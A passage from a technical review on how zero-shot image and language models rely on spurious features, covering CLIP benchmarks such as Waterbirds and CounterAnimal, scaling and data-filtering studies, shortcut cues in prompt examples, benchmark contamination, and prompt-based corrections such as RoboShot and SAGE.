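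*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether the background causes the errors. A large CLIP model had a worst-group accuracy of 83.6% on Waterbirds. Cutting out the bird with a segmentation model, which finds the outlines of objects, and putting it on plain grey raised this to 96.0%. That figure is optimistic because the researchers used the correct answer to help choose which cut-out object was the bird. Without this help, worst-group accuracy was 86.8%.

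Zero-shot prediction had no clear advantage here over training on labels. A smaller CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder had a worst-group accuracy of 72.9%, while ResNet-50 classifiers trained on Waterbirds with methods designed to counter spurious features scored between 77.2% and 91.8%.

How much a model relies on the background also depends on how it learns from its captions. When Ranasinghe and colleagues trained an ordinary CLIP model on 12 million image-text pairs, its accuracy on waterbirds fell from 80.2% on water backgrounds to 48.1% on land. The accuracy of a modified version trained on the same pairs fell only from 76.9% to 74.9%. The modified model kept the strongest signal from any part of the picture instead of summarising the whole picture in the usual way. It also started from networks already trained on other images and text, so the caption data was not its only training.

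The same kind of cue affects everyday objects. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) lists several for a pretrained CLIP model on ImageNet. The largest is a baby in pictures of baby pacifiers. Accuracy differed by 62.1% depending on whether a baby was present, and the typical wrong answer was "water bottle". For can openers, the cue was a can and the difference was 45.2%. These things naturally appear together in photographs and their captions, so a model can learn the link without a labelled dataset.

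### A test built from CLIP's mistakes

Researchers had designed most earlier robustness tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, therefore built a test called CounterAnimal around the weaknesses of CLIP:

1. They took names of animals from ImageNet's classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each from iNaturalist, a site where people share pictures of wildlife.
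2. They removed unclear or wrongly labelled pictures by hand and labelled the background of the rest as snow, grass, water, sky and so on.
3. They ran one zero-shot CLIP model on the pictures, with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers.
4. They kept the animals for which accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. Pictures with the background on which the model did best became the "easy" group, and those with the background on which it did worst became the "hard" group.

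The finished test has 7,174 easy pictures and 5,926 hard ones, covering 45 kinds of animal. The CLIP model in step 3 recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, its accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

Over the whole test, that model's accuracy fell from 67.1% on easy pictures to 37.0% on hard ones. Some of this 30-point drop comes from selection, because the researchers chose the pictures based on this model's errors. An OpenAI CLIP model with the same architecture but different training data is a fairer test, and its accuracy fell by 23.5 points. All 21 CLIP models in the comparison did 9 to 30 points worse on the hard pictures.

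Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-trained models are more robust than CLIP to these cues. The size of the difference depends on the models compared. This table pairs CLIP models with ImageNet models that have similar accuracy on the easy pictures. Each CLIP model's training data is in brackets.

| Zero-shot CLIP model | Easy | Hard | ImageNet model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
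| ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 73.1 | 56.6 | VGG-11 | 73.4 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | 82.2 | 66.3 | ResNet-50 | 81.4 | 66.1 |
| ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 85.4 | 70.3 | ViT-B/16 | 85.0 | 75.0 |
| ViT-L/14 (DataComp) | 89.3 | 79.9 | ConvNeXt-L | 89.1 | 81.5 |

On the hard pictures, the ImageNet models did about as well as CLIP in two of these pairs and better in the other two. CLIP therefore lost the large advantage it has on sketches and unusual photographs, but it did not fall behind by as much.

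Choosing the pictures by CLIP's errors also biases the comparison against CLIP. The tests with otters and water in *Spuriosity Rankings*, by Moayeri and colleagues, had the opposite bias, since their cues came from an ImageNet-trained network. Each kind of model looks better on the test built from the other's mistakes, as we would expect if the two rely on partly different cues.

### Why training on captions does not remove the cue

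Xue and colleagues had argued mathematically that training on detailed captions can reduce reliance on spurious features. Wang, Lin and colleagues analyse a similar model and reach a more pessimistic result, because they assume that the spurious feature is stronger. In their setting, the core feature has a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with variance σ². The spurious feature has a mean of +μ or −μ and variance τ², and its sign matches the class in a fraction p of the training pairs, where p is close to 1. On images where the spurious feature points to the wrong class, the error rate is at least approximately

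1 − Φ(κ), where κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μp) / √((1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μp − 1)²τ²)

Here Φ(κ) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below κ. The result applies when μ is at least (σ² + 2)/2, which might happen if the background fills most of the picture.

Suppose σ² = 1, τ² = 0.25 and p is almost 1. With μ = 1.5, κ is about zero and the model gets at least half of these images wrong. With μ = 2, κ is −0.4 and it gets at least 66% wrong. In the earlier example based on Xue and colleagues' analysis, where the grass was no stronger a signal than the cow, the model recognised 71% of cows without grass. The two analyses are compatible, and together they suggest that captions help with weak cues but not dominant ones.

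Wang, Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on images of nine classes of object against coloured backgrounds. In 80% of each class's training images, the background was that class's own colour. The captions named either only the object or both the object and the colour. Neither kind of caption made CLIP noticeably more robust than ordinary fine-tuning on labels.

### How much of the gap comes from backgrounds?

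CounterAnimal's easy and hard groups could differ in how hard the animal itself is to recognise, as well as in background. For example, a vulture in a tree has its wings folded, unlike one in the sky, and branches may hide part of it.

To estimate how much backgrounds matter, Rubinstein and colleagues cut the animals out and put them on plain grey, as they had done with Waterbirds. For a large CLIP model, the gap between easy and hard pictures fell from 15.0 points to 8.5, so backgrounds seem to account for a little under half of it. The rest may remain because the hard animals are harder to recognise. The estimate is rough, since cutting out an animal can also remove useful detail or leave an odd outline.

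Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, attribute even less of the gap to backgrounds. They divided each picture into regions that CLIP represents similarly, blocked the model's access to one region at a time, and measured how much less well the picture matched the predicted class name. They called an error background-driven if the most influential regions lay mainly in the background. A CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven. Background-driven errors therefore affected about 2.0% of easy pictures and 3.4% of hard ones, which explains only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap.

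Around 60% of the errors on CounterAnimal were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. Agarwal and colleagues also note that flamingos appear in different poses in the two groups. Pose may be a particular weakness of CLIP. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models with ImageNet classifiers and found that CLIP was generally more robust to changes in visual conditions but could be less robust to changes in an object's pose.

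But their method probably understates the effect of backgrounds. A model can rely mainly on a jaguar's spots and still predict "cheetah" because the jaguar is standing in grass. The spots would be the most influential region, so the error would not count as background-driven, even though a different background might have changed the answer.

Another experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggests that backgrounds matter a great deal for some classes. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 different settings, such as a beach, a kitchen or a railway track. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average compared with the original pictures. A few classes hardly changed, while three fell by more than 50 points. Some of this drop may come from flaws in the editing or from absurd combinations that would also slow down a person, but these are unlikely to explain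 drops of 50 points.

### Larger models and cleaner data

If zero-shot models learn spurious features from web data, larger models or more data might help. On CounterAnimal, larger CLIP models had smaller drops in accuracy, but models trained on more unfiltered data did not consistently do better. Dreyer and colleagues also found that larger CLIP models were better at telling real members of a class from misleading pictures.

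*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested this more broadly with 194 zero-shot models that match images with text. The models had between 63 million and 3.6 billion weights and came from 24 sources of training data. The researchers measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on two other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to decide whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Blond men are the rare group, and models usually do worst on them.

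Each UrbanCars image shows a car pasted onto a city or country background with a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The background and the added object are the two spurious features. The model must decide whether the car is a typical city car, such as a sedan, or country car, such as a pickup truck. The two types of car, two backgrounds and two kinds of added object make eight groups. In the hardest images, the background and the added object both match the wrong type of car.

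The table shows how closely the ranking of models by size, or by amount of training data, matched their ranking by performance. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

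Larger models often train on more data, so these correlations combine the effects of model size and amount of training data. Sarridis and colleagues therefore made 26 comparisons that varied only the size of the image network. On ImageNet, the larger model was better in 25 of them, by an average of 2.6 points. On CelebA, it was worse in 16 of the 26, with an average loss of 0.6 points. On UrbanCars, it was better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points.

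Size can still matter for particular models. In the tests by Rubinstein and colleagues, OpenAI's large CLIP model had a worst-group accuracy of 87.2% on UrbanCars, compared with 64.8% for its ResNet-50 version. The larger study shows that such improvements are not dependable. The disagreement with CounterAnimal may also come from differences between the tasks. CounterAnimal has 1,000 classes and requires fine distinctions between animals, which larger models are generally better at making. UrbanCars has only two classes, and accuracy on it depends more on resisting the spurious cues.

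ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of performance on UrbanCars. Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0% had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2%. Random guessing between two answers would score 50%, so the second model must have relied on something that systematically pointed to the wrong answer in its worst group.

The choice of training data made a large difference, which is consistent with the work of Fang and colleagues on CLIP's robustness. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection of about two billion image-text pairs, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while models trained on a similarly large unfiltered collection averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole 25-point gap to filtering, but the two averages come from different sets of models, so architecture or training methods may explain part of it. When they compared models with the same architecture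 family, image resolution and patch size, those trained on larger and better-filtered datasets still tended to do better.

No filter in that comparison was designed to remove links such as the one between cows and pickup trucks. Such filters mostly keep pairs whose text describes the image well. Accurate captions may help a model learn which part of an image a word refers to, but the study does not test this.

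### Models that answer questions about images

Newer systems such as GPT-4o can answer open questions about a picture without having to choose from a list of class names. They may still rely on which things usually appear together. For instance, a model might answer that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, even if the picture shows bright sunshine.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) searched for such mistakes among 11,225 real multiple-choice test questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. GPT-4o flagged 1,717 of these errors as possibly due to a spurious feature, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them. For each accepted error, the researchers generated ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it, for example sunny scenes with and without an umbrella. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three leading models was at least 30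 percentage points less accurate when the feature was present.

On the original 124 questions, none of the 15 models tested scored above 37.9%, while random guessing would score 40.7%. These low scores partly reflect how the questions were chosen, since GPT-4o had failed all of them. On the generated pictures, which give a fairer measure, the best model, o4-mini, scored 51.5% with the misleading feature present, and o3 scored 50.0%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored 82.0% and 85.5%. This gap is also partly a result of selection, since the researchers kept only cases in which the feature had misled some model, and the ordinary questions are about other pictures.

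Yang and colleagues also used labelled examples to reduce the problem, fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated pictures containing misleading features. Its accuracy on original questions with features absent from the fine-tuning data rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. General performance fell by about 14%, so the model may have become less able to use context that is normally helpful. In this case, avoiding labels would have left the model relying on spurious features, because those features came from earlier training and the labelled examples contradicted them.

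### Remembered facts in place of inference

Facts a language model learned in training can cause a similar problem. In natural language inference, the model may answer "entailment" regardless of the premise if the hypothesis matches those facts.

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) first asked LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown. They then paired the hypothesis with a premise about the same people or things but with a randomly chosen relation between them. For example, the premise "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail the hypothesis that he is a politician from Texas. The models were respectively 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when they had labelled the hypothesis true as when they had not.

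The prompts contained four worked examples because the models were close to chance without any. Four examples are too few to teach a link with particular facts, and LLaMA and PaLM had no training beyond pretraining, so the tendency must come from pretraining. Nearly 10% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis, so some answers counted as errors were correct. That is too few to explain a doubling unless these cases were heavily concentrated among the hypotheses that the models labeled true.

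To see what triggered recall of the training data, McKenna and colleagues replaced the names in genuine entailments. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the same holds for any other exporter and product. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, 66.5% with rarely mentioned names and 55.3% with common ones. It did worse with names that probably appeared more often in its training data, perhaps because it had memorised many facts about them and the new statement was not among those facts.

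The models also used word frequency as a cue. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one, as "sprint" entails "run". A model can therefore guess the direction of an entailment from which phrase is more common. With random premises and the names hidden, the three models were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when the premise used the rarer phrase. SNLI's crowd workers created a similar cue when they replaced "dog" with "animal", but these models could learn it from ordinary text.

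These habits had a large effect on performance. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when the facts it had memorized supported the right answer and 10.8 when they supported the wrong one. PaLM scored 79.1 and 31.5 in the same two cases. Replacing names with labels such as "location X" reduced PaLM's gap from 47.6 points to 11.5, but GPT-3.5's gap only fell from 74.2 to 48.3.

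*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares this problem with the hypothesis-only classifiers that Poliak and colleagues trained. In both cases the answer can ignore the premise, but the classifiers learned artefacts from labelled data, while the language models learned facts in pretraining. A zero-shot model may therefore not have learned that "cat" suggests contradiction in SNLI, but still ignore the premise and answer from those facts. The models in these experiments are now old, and later ones may be better at separating the content of a text from memorised facts.

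### Links between grammar and subject

Models can also learn to associate a type of sentence with a type of answer. In an example from *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, a model correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is located, but it also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

To study this under controlled conditions, the researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on facts from Wikipedia. They gave each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a book's author, its own grammatical pattern. They then tested whether the models could complete a fact when the sentence used the pattern of another kind.

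| OLMo-2 model | Usual pattern | Pattern from another subject | Usual pattern, key words replaced with opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 7 billion weights | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 13 billion weights | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

Changing the pattern roughly halved accuracy, while reversing the meaning of key words hardly affected it. The largest model depended on the pattern at least as much as the smallest. But the researchers had planted the link in the training data, so the experiment shows that language models can learn such a cue but doesn't show that ordinary pretraining teaches it.

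They therefore also tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of datasets rewritten as instructions. When judging the sentiment of tweets, the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored 0.85 with reworded versions of familiar instructions and 0.48 with reworded versions of unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, respectively.

These figures are harder to interpret because the researchers could not see which instructions each model had learned. They counted an instruction as familiar for a given example if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar if it answered wrongly. A slight rewording of an instruction that failed will often fail too, so some gap would appear even if the model had learned no link between grammar and subject.

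### "Zero-shot" models that have trained on the benchmark

FlanV2 also raises a more basic problem, which is that a model given no examples in its prompt could already have trained on thousands from the same dataset. After pretraining, developers usually put a language model through instruction tuning, which trains it on many tasks written as instructions with correct responses. To get enough examples, they reuse existing labelled datasets. These include SNLI, MultiNLI and SQuAD, which researchers also use to compare zero-shot models with fine-tuned ones.

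*Learning the Wrong Lessons* confirms that the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 trained on FlanV2 tasks that include e-SNLI, which adds written explanations to SNLI's sentence pairs and labels. The researchers could not confirm whether GPT-4o or Llama 4 had trained on the same data.

This training closely resembles prompt-based fine-tuning, which made RoBERTa-large rely more on word overlap. An instruction-tuned model could have learned SNLI's artefacts in the same way. It might have learned them less strongly than a model trained on SNLI alone, because a link between "cat" and contradiction is useless for most of its other training tasks, but that is a guess.

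Exposure to a dataset during training can distort a comparison between datasets in either direction. Suppose a model with no exposure would score 70% on SNLI and 65% on a second inference dataset. If its developers add SNLI to the tuning data, it might score 85% on SNLI and 65% on the other, so it would look less robust. If they add the second dataset instead, it might score 70% on SNLI and 80% on the other, so it would look more robust without having avoided any artefact. If they add both, we can learn very little about zero-shot prediction from the difference between the two scores.

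When developers publish their tuning data, anyone can check whether it includes a given dataset, but finding copies in a huge pretraining collection takes more work. For CLIP, Radford and colleagues ran a duplicate detector on 35 test datasets, split each into images with and without a close match in the training data, and compared accuracy on the two parts. The median overlap was 2.2%. The highest was 21.5%, but this raised overall accuracy on that dataset by only 0.2 points, perhaps because the text accompanying the training images often did not mention the answer.

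That procedure would need two changes to detect exposure to artefacts. It looks for copies of test examples, but a model can learn from SNLI's training examples that "cat" suggests contradiction without seeing the test set, so the search should cover the training examples too. It should also check whether the labels appear alongside them, since a model can't learn a link between a word and a label from unlabelled examples.

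When a model's training data is secret, researchers could look for traces of it in the model's answers. Gardner and colleagues gave an SNLI-trained model single words with the other sentence left empty. Researchers could run the same test on a supposedly zero-shot model, using words like "cat", which hardly anyone would connect with contradiction outside SNLI. A strong shift towards "contradiction" would suggest that the model had trained on SNLI or something very like it. Negative words such as "nobody" would be less useful, because a model could learn their link to contradiction from ordinary text.

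The most convincing check would be to instruction-tune the same pretrained model twice, once with SNLI in the mixture and once without, and compare the two versions on pairs where the artefacts point to the wrong answer. This would also measure how much harm SNLI's labels do when they are a small part of a varied collection.

Until such checks exist, good results from a chat model on SNLI, MultiNLI or SQuAD are weak evidence about how a model behaves when it hasn't seen the labels, however few examples the prompt contains. Older models such as RoBERTa-large, GPT-J and OPT did not go through instruction tuning, so they can't have seen the labels that way. The comparison of RoBERTa-large before and after fine-tuning is therefore better evidence for the argument than GPT-4's scores, even though RoBERTa-large was much worse at the task.

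## Can a prompt's examples and wording add or remove spurious features?

A model can also pick up a spurious feature from the prompt. Labelled examples in a prompt can contain the same kinds of patterns as a labelled dataset, even though the model never trains on them. But careful wording may counter a cue that the model learned in training. Researchers have tried this mainly with CLIP and similar image models.

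### How examples carry a cue without training

A language model predicts the next word from all the text before it. In in-context learning, that text includes the labelled examples, so the model computes

p(label | example 1, label 1, …, example k, label k, new input)

The examples in a prompt change the probability a model assigns to each label, though its weights stay the same. Suppose a prompt contains four labelled film reviews, and only the two positive ones end with the word "water". The examples fit both the rule "praise means positive" and the rule "water means positive". Patterns in ordinary text often continue, so a model trained to predict text learns to continue them and may follow either rule.

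Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted such cues in prompts that usually had four examples. They added a common word, or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the end of every example with one of the two labels. They then added the same cue to test inputs with the other label, so a model following the cue would get them wrong. The table shows averages over three sets of reviews and one set of social media posts, which the models had to classify as offensive or not.

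| OPT model | Accuracy without the cue | Points lost with the word | Points lost with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion weights | 84.1 | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7 | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8 | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| 13 billion | 90.0 | 18.9 | 32.9 |

The cue did little harm when it appeared only in the examples or only in the test inputs. On the review datasets, adding it to the examples alone changed the OPT models' accuracy by less than 5 points. The large drops therefore come from the link between the cue and the label.

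Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely on such cues more, but the evidence is uneven. The drop was about 30 points at every model size with the sentence, while only the largest model stood out with the word. In a second task, extracting a director's name or a departure date from a sentence, the average drop was 9.2 points for the smallest OPT model and 5.5 for the largest.

A single example can introduce a cue. In prompts with eight examples, a cue in one example lowered accuracy more than a cue in four. Choosing the examples that gave the best ordinary accuracy did not prevent the problem. Writing style could also act as a cue, for instance when the examples with one label were in Shakespearean English.

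The main experiment is a harder test than most real prompts because the cue matched the label perfectly and came just before the model had to answer. The cue had less effect when it was placed at random positions. But a prompt with only a few examples can easily contain, by accident, a cue that matches the label perfectly, as can a very small training sample.

### Which feature does a model prefer?

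*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, by Si and colleagues, tested which feature a model uses when its examples fit two natural features equally well. In one prompt, all the examples labelled 1 were positive film reviews and all those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for either sentiment or subject. The model's labels for positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews then showed which feature it was using.

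Si and colleagues gave prompts with 16 examples each to the original GPT-3 (davinci) and to text-davinci-002, a later version trained to follow instructions. Both models followed sentiment much more often than features such as the length of the review or its final punctuation mark. On natural language inference, the two models differed. The table shows how often each one followed the competing feature in MultiNLI when that feature and the entailment label pointed to different answers. A score of 50% would mean the model followed both equally often.

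| Competing feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Government text or telephone conversation | 89.1% | 39.5% |
| Word overlap | 69.5% | 39.2% |
| Length of the hypothesis | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 41.9% | 34.7% |

A prompt with few examples therefore leaves much of the choice of features to the model's earlier training. Relying on that training protects sentiment analysis from shallow cues, but it did not keep davinci from using word overlap in natural language inference. The later model may have done better because it had been trained on similar tasks during instruction tuning, possibly with labels from the same datasets. The study did not vary model size, so it can't confirm or refute the trend Tang and colleagues reported.

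Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards the intended feature. Before any change, davinci followed it 39.5% of the time, averaged over toxicity detection, inference and question answering. Describing the task in an instruction raised this by only 1.6 points. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words raised it by 11.9 points, and adding a fixed explanation to each example raised it by 14.4. For text-davinci-002, which started at 59.1%, the instruction helped most, adding 12.2 points. Changing half the examples so that they contradicted the competing feature added 12.9 points for davinci and 9.4 for text-davinci-002.

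### Several shortcuts, with and without examples

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* compared eight language models on six kinds of shortcut in natural language inference. Three are the word-overlap rules from HANS, and the others are negation, irrelevant phrases in various positions, and text rewritten in the style of the Bible. The researchers gave the models either no examples or three random ones from MultiNLI, and tested both setups with and without a request to reason step by step.

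The next table averages the results for the three HANS rules. It has separate columns for pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer and for all pairs, half of which the rule gets right.

| Model | Rule fails: no examples | Rule fails: three examples | Rule fails: no examples, step by step | All pairs: no examples | All pairs: three examples | All pairs: no examples, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
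| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 60.8 | 23.8 | 57.3 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4 | 84.5 | 87.5 | 85.1 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemini-Pro | 64.5 | 53.4 | 69.9 | 73.6 | 74.2 | 69.8 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 43.1 | 2.8 | 46.6 | 56.0 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.0 | 63.5 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 70.0 | 74.7 |

Three examples mostly made the models answer "entailment" more often, and had much less effect on how well they could tell pairs where the rule works from pairs where it fails. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 23.8% on the pairs where the rule fails but rose from 65.2% to 93.8% on the pairs where it works, so the first result alone makes the examples seem too harmful. A random set of three examples often has unequal numbers of each label, which may contribute to the shift toward "entailment".

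The paper concludes that larger models rely more on shortcuts, with or without examples in the prompt. For the three sizes of LLaMA2-Chat, the HANS results support this only with examples. On pairs where the rules fail, accuracy with three examples was 56.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 24.3% for the 13-billion and 2.8% for the 70-billion. Without examples, the figures were 37.3%, 16.3% and 43.1%.

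Irrelevant negation lowered even GPT-4's accuracy. When researchers added phrases such as "and green is not red" to MultiNLI hypotheses, which should not change the answer, zero-shot accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. With three worked examples that included step-by-step reasoning, it fell less, from 83.0% to 67.3%. These drops probably slightly overstate the model's reliance on negation, because one of the six added phrases, "and history never change", isn't obviously true.

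### Adding explanations to the examples

An example with only a label does not show why the label is right. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) added a written explanation to each of eight examples. It compared explanations written by people with ones GPT-3.5 wrote after seeing one human explanation for each label.

The model-written explanations raised all five language models' average accuracy across the test sets, most of which were challenge sets. GPT-3.5 improved from 62.4% to 69.7%, and Llama 2 from 60.3% to 63.6%. Human-written explanations helped only two of the models and slightly hurt the other three. The reason is unclear, although three of the four people who rated a sample of the explanations preferred the model-written ones.

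*Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) extended the method by giving a reason for every possible label. For the caption about two running dogs and the hypothesis that the pets are sitting on a couch, the prompt would include the best argument for entailment, neutral and contradiction, followed by the correct label. The model then had to write an argument for each label on the new pair before choosing one. This could make the model less likely to accept the first answer that a cue suggests.

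| Model and prompt | SNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, labels only | 91.0 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o, reasons for every label | 90.3 | 88.9 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, labels only | 87.2 | 73.1 | 81.1 | 58.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasons for every label | 84.0 | 85.4 | 81.6 | 66.4 |
| Phi-4, labels only | 85.5 | 81.0 | 81.1 | 69.5 |
| Phi-4, reasons for every label | 80.5 | 84.5 | 70.8 | 75.9 |

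The examples came from SNLI and Quora, so HANS and PAWS are the challenge sets. Accuracy on them rose for all three models, while accuracy on the original datasets usually fell. This could mean that the models relied less on the datasets' cues, that they followed harmless labelling conventions less closely, or both. GPT-4o's gain on HANS is too small to mean much. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-8B, improved on HANS but fell from 48.6% to 42.0% on PAWS.

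Much of the benefit of adding explanations to examples may come just from getting the model to reason. On three rounds of ANLI, an inference dataset whose writers tried to fool models, GPT-4o averaged 64.4% with ordinary examples. Asking it to think step by step raised this to 68.8%, about the same as the 68.2% it got with one explanation per example. With Honda and Oka's reasons for every label, it reached 70.9%.

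### Hundreds of examples

Newer models can accept far more examples than the 4 to 16 in most of these experiments. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) used up to 400 on mathematics problems and 250 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Accuracy was no higher than with a few examples, and in one case it was lower because the model made more formatting errors. These tests did not look for spurious features, so we can't tell from them whether long prompts teach a model more artefacts.

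The earlier calculations suggest that the answer would depend on the cue. A word that appears in 1% of SNLI's examples would appear about four times in a random prompt of 400, but detecting even a strong link to a label takes about seven occurrences. Sentence length and partial word overlap would be easy to detect. Counterexamples would remain scarce too, since a random prompt of 400 MultiNLI pairs has a 48% chance of containing none of the 727 exceptions to the overlap rule that Tu and colleagues counted. A user who knows about the overlap cue could do better by deliberately choosing a few counterexamples.

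### Removing a feature by naming it

With image models, naming a spurious feature can help to remove it from the model's representation. Since CLIP represents images and texts in the same form, a text about backgrounds can identify a direction in which images with different backgrounds differ. RoboShot, a 2024 method by Dyah Adila and colleagues, uses this idea without changing the model's weights. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, summarise its approach, which works roughly like this for Waterbirds:

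1. Describe the task to a language model and ask which features might mislead a classifier. It might name the background.
2. Use CLIP's text encoder to represent two opposite descriptions, such as "a water background" and "a land background". Subtract one list of numbers from the other and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
3. Remove the part of the image's representation h that lies along u:

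   h′ = h − (h · u)u

4. Strengthen useful features that the language model named, such as the shape of the bill, by adding to the part of h′ that lies along their directions.
5. Compare the result with the class names as usual.

An invented example shows the effect of step 3. Each representation has two numbers, the first for the bird and the second for the background, with positive values for waterbirds and water. A waterbird on land has h = (0.3, −0.6). The text "waterbird" is (0.8, 0.6), because its representation includes some water, and "landbird" is (−0.8, −0.6). The scores are −0.12 for waterbird and 0.12 for landbird, so CLIP wrongly labels the picture a landbird. If u is exactly the background direction, (0, 1), removing it changes h to (0.3, 0). The scores become 0.24 for waterbird and −0.24 for landbird, so CLIP labels the picture correctly.

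The correction can also introduce errors. The phrase "a water background" may be associated with waterbirds as well as water, so suppose that u is (0.6, 0.8) instead. A waterbird on water, with h = (0.3, 0.6), originally has a score of 0.6 for waterbird and is classified correctly. Removing this u leaves about (−0.10, 0.07), which gives waterbird a score of −0.03 and landbird 0.03. The image is now misclassified because the method removed information about the bird along with the background. Such errors can lower average accuracy even when accuracy on the worst group improves.

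Removing u from the representations of the class names instead gives the same scores, apart from differences in scaling. Another method, TIE, shifts an image's representation along the direction of the spurious feature instead of removing that direction. TIE requires a label for each test image's background, while its variant TIE* uses CLIP to predict that label.

### Choosing a prompt without knowing the feature

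All these methods need someone, or a language model, to suspect the right feature. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, tried to avoid this by choosing a prompt template separately for each image. They used 80 general templates, such as "a photo of a …", and gave each one a separation score:

separation = highest similarity with any class − lowest similarity with any class

SAGE classifies the image with the highest-scoring template. The reasoning is that a spurious feature often raises the score of the wrong class while the object raises the score of the right one, so the two class scores end up close together. A template less affected by the spurious feature should separate them more.

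This need not be true if the spurious feature is stronger than the object. With two classes, the separation score is the absolute difference between their similarities, so it can be high even when the model picks the wrong class. Ye and colleagues still found on CelebA that templates with higher separation tended to have higher worst-group accuracy for all five models they tested.

Averaged over those models, SAGE raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 36.7% to 44.9% and average accuracy from 84.1% to 88.9%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.3% to 80.6% and average accuracy from 81.1% to 83.4%. Average accuracy fell only on VLCS, which combines four photo collections. The drop was 0.3 points, while worst-group accuracy rose from 23.0% to 33.8%.

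Some of the gain on Waterbirds comes from replacing a poor default prompt. A template picked at random from the 80 had a worst-group accuracy of 40.1%, so the selection rule added 4.8 of the 8.2 points. On CelebA, random templates were no better than the default, so the gain there seems to come from the rule.

### Using reference images as well as words

Density-Aware Translation needs more information than SAGE and achieves larger gains. It starts with prompts for every combination of class and spurious feature, such as "waterbird on land", and a set of reference images for each combination. It then adjusts the similarity s between a new image and each prompt:

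adjusted similarity = s / (D + ε)^λ

D measures how far the image lies from the reference images of that group, relative to how far those images lie from one another. It is about 1 for a typical member and higher for an outlier. The constant ε only prevents division by very small numbers, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment.

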